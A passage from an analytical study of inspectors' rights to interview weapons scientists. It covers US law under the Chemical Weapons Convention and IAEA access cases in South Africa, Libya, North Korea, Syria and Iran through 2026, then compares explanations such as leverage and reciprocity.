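The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. If an inspector learned a company's valuable process and passed it to a competitor, the company could argue that the American government had helped to take its property and owed it compensation.

Rotunda thought the treaty did little to prevent such leaks. In a challenge inspection, it lets a government withhold confidential information unrelated to the convention, but almost everything valuable at a chemical plant may be related to it. He also asked how a company could prove it had lost a secret if the inspector had gone home and ignored an American subpoena. He answered that the American government should bear the cost, since it had let the inspector in. Stockton and colleagues had also recommended compensation.

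Section 103 of the implementing law that the U.S. Congress passed in October 1998 made the United States liable to claims of this kind. That may have reassured companies that worried, as Pfizer had during the Russian visits of 1994, about what inspectors would remember. But compensation does not restore a secret, and a company may find it hard to show what the secret was worth without describing it in court.

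Compensation also does not undo an unlawful search. Stockton and colleagues had wanted to ban injunctions, the court orders that could stop an inspection in advance, and let people claim damages afterwards. A bill introduced in 1997 included such a ban. Hersey and Ventura argued that the ban was unconstitutional, and Rotunda pointed out that the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches rather than allowing them in return for compensation. They had the stronger argument, because damages would not restore a person's privacy after inspectors had wrongly searched his home.

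### The 1998 implementing law

Congress gave private owners more protection than the 1992 study had recommended. The U.S. Code section *No abridgement of constitutional rights* bars the government from making anyone waive a constitutional right for the purposes of the convention as a condition of receiving a federal contract or any other federal benefit. A second section, *Protection of constitutional rights of contractors*, repeats the ban in procurement law. The government therefore cannot use its purchasing power to get inspectors into a plant.

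The U.S. Code also lets an owner withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The government then needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection. This is stricter than the Justice Department's 1996 plan, which would have allowed administrative warrants for challenge inspections of declared plants. The regulations give owners four hours to decide. If they have not consented by then, the government asks a judge for a warrant. For challenge inspections, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) assigns that request to the Justice Department, with help from the Commerce Department.

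Congress went further by letting the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The convention lets governments protect secrets through managed access, but it does not give them a general right to keep inspectors out. The UK government tells companies that member states cannot refuse an inspection. If the United States used its exception, other members could fairly claim the same one. Reciprocity can therefore weaken a treaty after countries sign it, as well as while they negotiate it.

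The U.S. Code also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. It bars employees of the federal agencies that enforce environmental and workplace safety rules from going along. This reduces the risk that a company will be fined for environmental or safety violations after admitting weapons inspectors. However, the FBI agent's presence will not reassure an engineer who is worried about having committed a crime.

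Congress did not adopt the 1992 proposals on compelled answers in its rules for inspections, which contain no subpoena power for interviews and no grant of immunity. The law lets inspectors look at everything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records, processes, structures and vehicles, but does not mention conversations.

The Commerce Department dealt with those in its regulations. *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, published by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lets inspectors "conduct formal interviews of facility personnel". An owner who consents to an inspection also consents to interviews with the staff. But nobody may tell inspectors about technology on the government's list of military exports without official permission. That list covers technical data on Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the best-known nerve agents and have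 almost no peaceful uses. An engineer who answers a question about these chemicals, which concern inspectors most, could therefore break export law.

### Personnel records

The 1998 law excludes "personnel data" from inspections "unless required by the Convention", and treats pricing, research and patent data the same way. The exception could matter because the convention entitles inspectors to see records they consider relevant. If only a shift roster could show that a reactor had stood idle in March, a company might have to produce the roster. But the exception would not justify demanding a list of every chemist in the company, let alone the country, because nothing in the convention requires one.

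Congress could change this rule by passing another law. The Constitution would probably be a smaller obstacle to a personnel declaration than to compelled interviews, because the government can get names from employers. Americans generally have no Fourth Amendment claim over business records that someone else holds. In a 1984 case that Stockton and colleagues cite, the Supreme Court let the Labor Department demand an employer's payroll records without a warrant.

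A federal agency that collected such names would have to comply with the Privacy Act of 1974. The act restricts what agencies may do with their files on citizens and permanent residents, but it has many exceptions, and Congress could add one for a treaty. People on the list might also claim a constitutional right to keep personal information private, though the Supreme Court has never settled whether that right exists. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), scientists and engineers who worked for a NASA contractor objected to questions in their background checks. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the right existed but ruled against them, partly because the Privacy Act protected their answers from public disclosure.

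That reasoning is weaker if the files go abroad, because an American court can punish an American official who leaks a list but has little power over a foreign inspector with diplomatic immunity. A list limited to names, employers and fields of work would be easier to defend than one that included home addresses or medical histories, which inspectors would hardly need.

### What *Bond* decided

The Supreme Court has considered the implementing law only in a case unrelated to inspections. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the car door, letterbox and doorknob of the friend, who suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the part of the 1998 law that makes it a crime for individuals to use chemical weapons.

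In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that the conviction should be overturned. Six of them held that Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover a local crime of this kind, which Pennsylvania could punish on its own. That let them avoid deciding whether Congress can use a treaty to justify laws it would otherwise have no power to pass, though a 1920 decision suggests that it can. The other three justices thought the prosecution was unconstitutional.

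The Court did not strike down the convention or the inspection rules, and it did not address whether anyone has to answer an inspector's questions. Even if the three justices' view had prevailed, inspections might not have changed much, because Congress can regulate the chemical industry under its ordinary power over interstate commerce. The Court has not ruled on the Fourth Amendment objections or the Fifth Amendment problem.

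### An engineer who will not answer

Suppose an engineer named Martin works at a private plant in Ohio that makes a Schedule 2 chemical. The owner has agreed to a routine inspection. The records show that one reactor stopped for three weeks in March, and the inspectors want Martin to explain why. He says he would rather not answer, while a Commerce Department official and an FBI agent listen.

The inspectors cannot force Martin to speak. They can ask someone else, examine the maintenance log, send the American government a written question and record what happened. The company has more influence over him because it agreed to interviews when it consented to the inspection. It can tell him to cooperate and perhaps dismiss him if he refuses, since the Fifth Amendment restrains the government and not a private employer acting on its own. The company itself has no Fifth Amendment right to withhold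 its records.

The government has a weak case for making Martin talk. If the owner had refused consent, the inspectors could have entered with an administrative warrant, but a warrant to search a building does not oblige anyone in it to talk. The 1998 law makes it illegal to wilfully impede an inspection, and a prosecutor could argue that Martin's silence did so. A court might reply that Congress meant acts such as locking doors or shredding documents. The law also lets federal courts order people to do what it or the convention requires, but the convention places its duties on governments, and nothing in it requires an engineer to speak.

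The Fifth Amendment protects Martin's silence if he fears that the truth would expose him to prosecution, but not if he merely dislikes foreigners or wants to protect a trade secret. Suppose the reactor stopped because he had illegally dumped a batch of chemicals. Prosecutors who suspected a crime could summon him before a grand jury, a panel that investigates in secret, and obtain immunity for him. He would then have to answer or risk jail for contempt. But the grand jury would be investigating for American prosecutors, and its secrecy rules could keep his answers from the inspectors.

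The final text suggests that Martin's refusal to answer does not by itself put the United States in breach of the treaty, although Stockton and colleagues thought that such a refusal "presumably would breach" the draft. Paragraph 46 requires the government to furnish the information that inspectors need, and it can often do that without Martin. If the log and a colleague's account explain the stoppage, there is no breach. There probably would be one if the government itself had ordered Martin to keep quiet without a good reason.

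The case is difficult when only Martin knows the answer. The clause in Part X on constitutional limits would not help the United States, because it applies to challenge inspections and covers searches and proprietary rights, but not self-incrimination. Under general international law, a government cannot use its own constitution to excuse a breach. The United States might have to offer Martin immunity or accept an unresolved finding in the inspectors' report. According to the UK government, inspectors very rarely record such an "uncertainty", but it gets a lot of attention from other member states when they do.

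Many other countries would face a version of this problem. For *A Comparative Study of the Legal Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tanzman, Gualtieri and colleagues (1993) asked legal scholars about 18 foreign countries. Most protected people from having to incriminate themselves, but they differed on whether the state could make a witness talk by granting immunity.

The study listed China among the countries whose courts could not review a ratified treaty and where officials did not ordinarily need a warrant to inspect a business. These findings are more than thirty years old, but if they still hold, a Chinese engineer in Martin's position would have fewer legal ways to refuse an interview the government wanted. The engineer would also have less protection after saying something the government did not want to hear. Inspectors might therefore find interviews easier to get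 in China than in the United States, but candid answers harder to get, even though paragraph 46 binds both countries equally.

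## States that opened up or were pressed to, 1993 to 2026

Nuclear inspectors have a weaker right to question people than chemical inspectors. They work for the IAEA, which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Nearly every country has accepted these checks, called safeguards, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept them, so only the other members are bound on equal terms. Those five also hold the vetoes in the Security Council.

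### What ordinary safeguards let inspectors ask of people

The IAEA's founding statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" whose job involves safeguarded material or facilities. In practice, inspectors rely on the agreement each state has signed with the agency, and the standard agreement is much narrower. It lets them examine records, measure nuclear material, and install cameras and seals, but it does not mention interviews. The state may send an official with them.

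The agency can also ask for a special inspection if it thinks a state has not told it enough, but this covers additional information and locations, not people. Robert Kelley (2023), an American nuclear weapons engineer who inspected South Africa, Iraq and Libya for the IAEA, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in effect forfeited even this right by hardly ever using it. He writes that the agency prefers "transparency visits", which both sides can call voluntary.

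In 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA's members agreed on the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign to give inspectors more access. Rich Hooper, who managed the reform programme that led to it, says in the PNNL recordings that access to individuals was one of the major lessons of Iraq. The protocol hardly reflects that lesson. The access clause quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* concerns locations, which inspectors may visit "on a selective basis". For certain private nuclear research, states need only describe the work and say where it takes place. They must make every reasonable effort to identify the "person or entity" involved, but only for places outside a nuclear site that the agency thinks may be connected with that site. This covers only a small part of what a personnel declaration would contain, and a company's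 name may be enough to meet the requirement. The preamble mentions individuals only in connection with the agency's duty to respect their rights.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, pointed out in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008) that neither the standard agreement nor the protocol spells out access to people. He argued that the statute should take precedence over both, but admitted that the agency's staff had not felt able to act on it. A government could reply that it had agreed only to the narrower text. Goldschmidt may have the better legal argument, but inspectors can hardly rely on a right that their agency does not try to enforce.

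Like the 1998 law on chemical inspections, the American law that implements the protocol, reproduced by Counsel Stack, excludes "personnel data" from inspections unless the protocol requires it.

Ordinary safeguards do not guarantee inspectors even an escorted interview. Inspectors still talk to plant staff all the time, for instance when an operator explains why two sets of figures disagree. But these conversations depend on the state's goodwill, and the state can choose who speaks and have an official present. One inspector in the PNNL recordings doubted that any treaty would provide the access inspectors had in Iraq unless a country was forced to agree to it.

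### South Africa

South Africa provided similar access without being forced to. It joined the NPT in July 1991, having already dismantled six nuclear bombs and the parts of a seventh. Its first declaration to the IAEA listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium, the material used in the bombs, but not its past use, which the treaty did not require South Africa to disclose. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The next day, two IAEA inspectors who were already in the country visited some of the places where South Africa had built the bombs.

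The government then promised the agency access "anytime, anyplace to anyone" in a letter, as the head of the inspection team recalls in the PNNL recordings. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the inspectors had extensive discussions with technical staff at the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had enriched the uranium, and at Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. They reconstructed the programme's history from documents and "interviews with principal personnel" at the sites. The agency did not name these people or say whether officials sat in. The interviews were probably closer to escorted than private, since both organisations belonged to the state, but neither side seems to have complained.

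The inspectors needed the staff because many of the documents were gone. A week before his speech, De Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's remaining papers, and staff had mostly finished by the day before it. But the enrichment plant had kept 15 years of detailed operating records. Hooper used them to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have made, before looking at how much South Africa had declared. His estimate depended on how much uranium the plant had lost through chemical reactions peculiar to its design. Only the people who had run the plant and the scientists who had tried to solve this problem properly understood it. Hooper says the inspectors would have had "no chance" without their cooperation. The agency found that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

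Even South Africa set two limits. According to Kelley, who carried out the weapons investigation, inspectors could not ask who had supplied the programme from abroad, because the answers could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in the country. They also could not ask about the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the bombs, because that could have exposed ordinary military secrets. He thought both limits reasonable and says they did not stop the inspectors from reaching a conclusion. The first limit may have helped, since engineers who did not have to incriminate their suppliers could speak more freely about everything else.

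A government that has given up its weapons gains from this kind of openness because a cheating government would find it hard to copy. If South Africa had hidden a bomb, each additional engineer it let inspectors choose would have increased the risk of exposure, but since it had nothing hidden, each interview could only make its declaration more believable. Kelley spent about 30 days in the field on the weapons inquiry, and the agency understood most of the programme within six months. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under ordinary safeguards, which the United States and its allies would hardly have allowed a country they distrusted. Openness did not immediately satisfy every accounting rule, and the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

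De Klerk was under some pressure. South Africa had been under sanctions for years, African governments were demanding proof that the programme was over, and the team's leader says the inspectors would eventually have had to ask about the uranium, because South Africa had far more than a research reactor needed. The head of the Atomic Energy Corporation later said that the government had kept quiet until 1993 partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those then taking place in Iraq. Still, the government could have stayed silent about the bombs without breaking the treaty or risking a war. This is the clearest case of a state choosing to give inspectors broad access to its weapons scientists.

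The United States, as well as the IAEA, learned from these scientists. Frank Pabian writes in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995) that he too had interviewed the programme's leading scientists. Pabian worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the US Department of Energy paid for his report.

### Libya

In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British specialists had already visited secretly twice that autumn, and Libyan scientists and officials had described their work to them. The IAEA began its own visits before the end of December, and its reports rely heavily on what Libyan staff told it about imports and experiments going back to the 1980s.

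Libya had not signed anything that obliged it to provide these people. According to Kelley, one of the two inspectors who looked for signs of a bomb design programme, the inspectors and the Libyan research board that ran the nuclear programme chose the sites together, and Libyan government drivers took the inspectors there. Mid-level officials could not approve a request on the spot, but the answer usually came the next day and was almost always yes, except when the inspectors asked for documents. Kelley thinks Libya withheld those mainly because they could have exposed corruption.

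At Libya's missile factories, some of the nuclear officials escorting the inspectors walked out of the meetings because the missile staff resented the money spent on the nuclear programme and did not want them there. The inspectors learned that the managers of the two programmes knew each other well, which mattered because the missile factories had furnaces that Libya could have adapted to melt uranium for a bomb.

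The Libyan interviews were therefore mostly escorted and arranged by the host. They were useful, but the inspectors had little to compare them with, because no government had briefed the two weapons inspectors on the programme. Kelley found no evidence that the nuclear officials had hidden anything. Libya's chemical declaration was less complete. The government that took power in 2011 found and declared mustard-gas shells that its predecessor had withheld.

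People still disagree about whether Libya chose to disarm or was forced to. Those who think it was forced can point out that Libya gave in nine months after the invasion of Iraq and two months after the seizure of the ship. Those who think it chose can reply that Libya had approached Britain before the invasion began, that the programme was failing, and that the Security Council had already lifted its own sanctions in September 2003. American sanctions remained, however, and Libya wanted to return fully to the oil market. Kelley calls accepting inspections a "wise voluntary move" but also writes that Libya was under huge pressure and feared it might be next after Iraq.

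Libya's decision to open up can be described as both voluntary and coerced. Nobody had ordered it to admit inspectors to its missile factories, and the Security Council never passed a resolution on the case. But a government that fears invasion cannot refuse as easily as South Africa could. According to Kelley, Libya stopped cooperating soon after the United States and Britain announced great progress and sanctions ended, which suggests that it mainly wanted relief from outside pressure. South Africa's openness lasted longer, perhaps because it had wanted a good reputation as well as the end of sanctions.

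### North Korea and Syria

In the early 1990s North Korea briefly offered the IAEA access to any place at any time, but it withdrew the offer when the agency's samples contradicted its declaration. By 2008 it had tested a nuclear bomb and was negotiating with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea in the six-party talks. That June it handed over a declaration of its plutonium programme and blew up the cooling tower of its main reactor.

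On 12 July the six governments issued a communiqué that listed visits to facilities, reviews of documents and "interviews with technical personnel" as ways to verify the declaration. They could add other measures only by unanimous agreement. The communiqué did not require a list of names or specify who would choose the personnel or whether North Korean officials would attend the interviews.

The talks broke down over issues other than the interviews. The United States proposed a detailed plan that included sampling and access to undeclared sites. North Korea rejected it and in August stopped disabling its reactor. In October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, saying that the two sides had agreed on sampling and on visits to undeclared sites by mutual consent. North Korea replied in November that it had agreed only to the three methods in the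 communiqué. A last meeting in Beijing in December failed to produce a written plan. The following April North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors, and the interviews never began.

North Korea was therefore willing to let foreigners question its technicians but not to let them take a sample. This was understandable, since inspectors in 1992 had learned more from a few smears of dust than the government expected. It could coach a technician, who would have had good reason to repeat the official story to protect his family. The American, British and Russian negotiators of 1993 had likewise kept the clause on staff while restricting sampling. Governments that control the people being interviewed do not always regard interviews as the most intrusive part of an inspection.

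Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in September 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. In Resolution 2118 the Security Council ordered Syria to allow "immediate and unfettered access to individuals" whom the OPCW had grounds to consider important for its work. This requirement went well beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria was just joining, but unlike Resolution 1441, the text did not mention private interviews, interviews abroad or a list of names. Syria's declaration remained full of gaps, and the OPCW could talk to some of the programme's former staff more freely only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

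### Iran and the people it would not produce

The longest-running dispute over access to named scientists is with Iran. It began after an opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from late 2003 until February 2006. Cooperation was relatively good in these years, but the IAEA found that the protocol did little to help it meet people.

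Goldschmidt lists the interviews the agency requested in Iran. In 2005 it asked to talk to two officials who had tried to buy equipment for the Physics Research Centre, a military-linked body whose site Iran had since demolished. By May 2008 it had still not interviewed one of them. It also asked to see the former and current heads of a uranium mine project but met only the current one, who had taken over in 2002 and could hardly explain earlier decisions. Iran also did not let the agency meet people whom intelligence reports linked to warhead work.

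When Iran allowed an interview, it often took place months or years after the request, in an Iranian government office, with several officials present and probably a government camera running. Goldschmidt thought such interviews had very little value. Iran also made its own recordings of meetings and kept the agency's copies under seal in Iran, so analysts at the agency's Vienna headquarters could not replay them.

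The scientist the IAEA most wanted to meet was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who, according to its later reports, had run Iran's secret work on nuclear weapons until 2003. In March 2007 the Security Council put him on a public sanctions list and noted in his entry that Iran had refused the IAEA's request to interview him. In effect, the refusal was part of the Council's stated reason for sanctioning him.

Goldschmidt proposed that whenever the IAEA found a state in breach of its safeguards agreement, the Security Council would automatically order that state to accept a temporary protocol. Inspectors could then interview people within 24 hours at their workplace or another suitable location, record the conversation and bring their own interpreters. The rule would have applied to every non-nuclear state, but not to the five powers that would have had to adopt it. The Council never adopted the rule, but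 in Resolution 1929 of June 2010 it stated that Iran's duty to cooperate included giving the agency access "without delay to all sites, equipment, persons and documents" that it requested. The United States and China both voted for the resolution, but Iran still did not make Fakhrizadeh available.

### What the 2015 nuclear deal provided

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its enrichment in return for the end of most sanctions. During the negotiations, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly ruled out letting foreigners interview its nuclear scientists. The final text did not include a right to interview them.

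Instead, Iran would again apply the Additional Protocol. François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Iran, explained that the protocol allows inspectors to request access to military sites too, but only on defined grounds connected with nuclear material or fuel research. The deal added a time limit. If Iran and the agency could not settle a request within 14 days, a commission of the parties could decide the matter by majority vote, and Iran would have to comply within 24 days of the original request. This procedure covered only locations, so a scientist, or his government on his behalf, could refuse an interview without triggering the time limit.

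The deal also ended Resolution 1929 and its reference to persons. In December 2015 the agency reported that Iran had carried out a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and its board closed the inquiry into that work. The inspectors had never met Fakhrizadeh, who had directed the weapons work, and had to piece together its history largely without him. The six powers evidently decided that limits on Iran's centrifuges were worth more to them than his testimony. That was probably a reasonable exchange, since centrifuges produce the material for a bomb.

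### The killing of Iranian scientists

Iran has argued that naming scientists to inspectors, or letting inspectors interview them, helps assassins choose targets. Many of its scientists have been killed since 2010.

| Date | Victim | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, physicist | Bomb on a motorcycle in Tehran |
| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari, nuclear engineer | Bomb on his car; a second bomb injured Fereydoon Abbasi, another nuclear scientist |
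| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad, electrical engineer | Shooting in Tehran |
| 11 January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, official at the Natanz plant | Magnetic bomb on his car |
| 27 November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Ambush on a road east of Tehran |
| June 2025 | At least 14 scientists, by Israel's count, including Abbasi | Israeli strikes during the 12-day war |

Iran blamed Israel for the attacks before 2025, which Israel did not officially acknowledge. It openly claimed those of June 2025.

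A week after Ahmadi Roshan's death, an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the killers had probably used information from the Council's own sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with Iranian scientists. Iranian officials said that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors. The agency replied that it did not know him. In June 2025 Iranian state media reported that captured Israeli documents showed the agency had given Israel the names of scientists who were later killed.

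The accusation about the sanctions list is partly true. Of the six people attacked between 2010 and 2020, the Security Council had publicly listed two, Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh, in March 2007, so nobody had to leak their names. But the list does not explain the other four attacks, and Israel would hardly have needed it to discover Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies already regarded as the head of the weapons programme.

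The evidence that inspectors passed on secret information is much weaker. Iran's claims come from a government in a bitter dispute with the agency, and a meeting with inspectors shortly before a murder does not show that the meeting led to it. Israel also had better sources. In January 2018 its agents stole much of the archive of Iran's old weapons programme from a warehouse in Tehran, and three months later Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed Fakhrizadeh's picture on television and told viewers to remember his name. An assassin also has to know where a target lives and which road he will take on a given morning, and inspectors would rarely learn this from an interview about centrifuges.

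Iran's worry is still reasonable, because inspection bodies do leak. In 1999 American officials admitted that their intelligence services had used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq for spying. Kelley writes that IAEA employees undergo no formal security vetting and that the agency lost its files on the day-to-day inspections in South Africa. He also writes that when the Iraqi defector Hussein Kamal met UN inspectors in Jordan, Kamal recognised their interpreter and demanded that he leave the room, saying "He works for me!" An interpreter could also report to a foreign intelligence service.

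Besides names, an interview can reveal whose loss would hurt a programme most, which is what someone planning an assassination would like to know. For example, inspectors might ask five engineers who solved a particular problem with a detonator, and all five might name the same colleague. A personnel declaration that included specialities and dates of service would make it easier to draw similar conclusions about thousands of people at once.

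The killings harmed verification whether or not inspectors had anything to do with them. They removed witnesses who might have explained what Iran had done before 2003, beginning with the two men the Security Council had named. They also gave Iran a reason to restrict inspections. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law to end the country's voluntary use of the Additional Protocol unless other countries lifted sanctions, and the government stopped applying it in February 2021.

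### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 deal to bring back the old Security Council resolutions. They hold that Resolution 1929 is in force again and that Iran must therefore give the IAEA access to any person the agency asks for. Iran, Russia and China deny that the resolutions came back.

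The agency does not appear to have publicly used this clause. Its public demands have been about bombed sites and the whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), inspectors had still not returned to the key nuclear sites by October 2026, and a second war, which began on 28 February, had damaged more facilities.

Access seemed close for a few days in June 2026. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead. Tehran immediately objected that visits would have to wait for a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Two days later Grossi repeated that the agreement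 provided for access, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), although Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to allow it.

In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not inspect the bombed sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Ordinary safeguards have no such protocol, so this new condition could delay inspections for a long time. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, answered in November that blaming Iran for the interruption meant blaming the victim, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid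 continued military threats* (2026) reported.

The agency may have concentrated on sites because finding the uranium is more urgent than learning the programme's history. It would also be awkward to ask for access to scientists after Israel had killed at least 14 of them in less than two weeks. Iran could plausibly argue that any request for a named engineer would help Israel choose its next targets, and the engineer might well fear the same.

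### Access and pressure compared

| Case | Access to people on paper | Access in practice | Pressure on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, from 1993 | Access to "anyone", offered by letter | Interviews with leading staff, probably arranged by the host | Low to moderate: suspicion and recent sanctions, but no threat of war |
| Libya, 2003 to 2004 | No written right to interviews | Mostly escorted interviews, until sanctions ended | High: American sanctions and fear of invasion |
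| North Korea, 2008 | Interviews with technical staff, conditions left open | None under the communiqué | Moderate to high: sanctions and offers of aid, but it had the bomb |
| Syria, from 2013 | Unfettered access to individuals, by order of the Security Council | Limited until the government fell | Very high: threat of American strikes |
| Iran, 2003 to 2015 | Nothing firm at first; access to "persons" under a Council resolution from 2010 | Few, late and escorted interviews | High: sanctions and, from 2010, assassinations |
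| Iran, June 2025 to December 2026 | The same resolution, whose return Iran disputes | No public sign of interviews | Extreme: two wars |

Pressure explains the written rights of access to specialists fairly well. The Security Council imposed duties on Syria and Iran that its permanent members had not accepted for their own weapons scientists, and none of these arrangements let the inspected state question another state's scientists. South Africa is the exception, since it wrote its own promise and was under less pressure than any of the other states.

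Pressure explains much less about whom inspectors met. South Africa, which faced no threat of war, provided the most useful witnesses, while Iran produced very few under sanctions and apparently none after being bombed. Libya cooperated even though it was afraid, but it was also abandoning a programme that had not worked and could expect a reward within months. Iran in 2026 wanted to keep its nuclear programme, had not obtained a final peace agreement, and had good reason to think its scientists were safer if nobody knew where to find them.

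## Competing explanations for the pattern

Governments under heavy pressure gave inspectors the strongest written rights to question specialists, but pressure may not have been the cause. Most of these governments had also run hidden weapons programmes, and the states that demanded access did not have to grant it in return. At least six explanations could account for the pattern:

- Leverage: a state grants strong access only if refusing would bring something worse, such as war or ruin.
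- Reciprocity: victors can write demanding rules because they do not have to obey them, while peers must allow whatever they ask for.
- The transparency-security trade-off: interviews that could prove compliance would also reveal too much else.
- Suspicion: inspectors want interviews when they have to reconstruct a hidden programme, and coerced states are often ones that others have caught hiding one.
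- Less need: satellites could count what the Cold War treaties limited, so nobody had to ask.
- Domestic law: some governments cannot make their citizens answer.

In the table below, "suspected" means other governments had specific reasons to think the state had run a hidden programme. "Reciprocal" means the states that wrote the rules also had to follow them.

| Case | Coerced | Suspected | Reciprocal | Highest grade of access agreed or ordered | What inspectors got |
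|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany under Versailles, 1919–1927 | Yes | Later | No | Partial personnel declaration (airmen) | Answers from the government |
| Occupied Germany, from 1946 | Yes | Known programmes | No | Personnel declaration; private interviews needed no agreement | Staff registers; questioning without German officials |
| INF and START, 1987 and 1991 | No | Only in general | Yes | None | Answers through escorts |
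| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Yes | Yes | No | Duty to answer questions, conditions open | Many interviews |
| American, British and Russian statement, 1992 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Interviews, conditions open | Some questioning, at civilian sites only |
| South Africa, from 1993 | Hardly | Yes | No | Access to "anyone", conditions open | Interviews with leading staff |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from 1997 | No | No | Yes | Escorted interview | Routine interviews; no challenge inspections |
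| Additional Protocol, from 1997 | No | No | Not for nuclear powers | None | Informal talks with plant staff |
| Draft biological weapons protocol, 2001 | No | No | Yes | No firm right | Nothing; the talks collapsed |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Yes | Yes | No | Personnel declaration, private interviews and interviews abroad | Incomplete lists; few private interviews; none abroad |
| Libya, 2003–2004 | Partly | Yes | No | Nothing in writing | Mostly escorted interviews |
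| Iran, 2003–2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Access to "persons" from 2010 | Few, late and escorted interviews |
| North Korea, 2008 | Partly | Yes | No | Interviews with technical staff, conditions open | None |
| Syria, from 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | Access to individuals, conditions open | Limited access until 2024 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Partly | Yes | No | None | No meeting with the head of the weapons work |
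| Iran, 2025–2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Access to "persons", if the old resolution applies | No public sign of interviews |

### Leverage and reciprocity

Leverage explains well why strong states avoid having to give inspectors access to their specialists. Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of making germ weapons from 1979, but their experts did not get into Soviet laboratories until 1991. When secret American biodefence projects were revealed in 2001, nobody had the power to send inspectors to question the people who ran them.

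Leverage is less useful for explaining what inspectors ask for. The Allies could have demanded far more than a list of airmen in 1919, and the Security Council could have ordered private interviews in Iraq in 1991 instead of 2002. South Africa offered access to anyone although no country was threatening it with war. Almost by definition, a government will allow interviews it dislikes only when refusing would be worse for it, but this does not explain when anyone will demand them.

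A state can also face great pressure overall but little on any particular day. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam Hussein could expect at worst continued sanctions and very limited military strikes if he held up inspectors for an hour or two while his officials cleaned a site. UNMOVIC got most of its private interviews only once an invasion looked close, when refusing had become much more dangerous.

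The best evidence for reciprocity comes from governments that wanted to inspect others but resisted the same kind of inspection themselves. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) found that British officials in the 1920s believed the intrusive Allied supervision of Germany worked and worried about losing it. Yet Britain resisted similar inspections when disarmament conferences considered them for all countries. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the missiles that the INF Treaty later banned. American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to inspect American factories.

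Iraq tried to invoke the same principle. When it agreed in 2002 to readmit inspectors, it stipulated that the UN must also apply the disarmament rules to Israel, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*. Resolution 1441 nevertheless bound only Iraq.

Reciprocity makes access harder to agree to but does not rule it out, since members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept escorted interviews on equal terms. How much a state minds reciprocity depends largely on what its specialists could reveal, because reciprocal access would matter much less if visitors learned nothing of value.

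### The Coe and Vaynman model

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons, given that arming is expensive and each side's buildup usually cancels out the other's. They doubted that fear of cheating was a sufficient explanation, because a state that means to comply could dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

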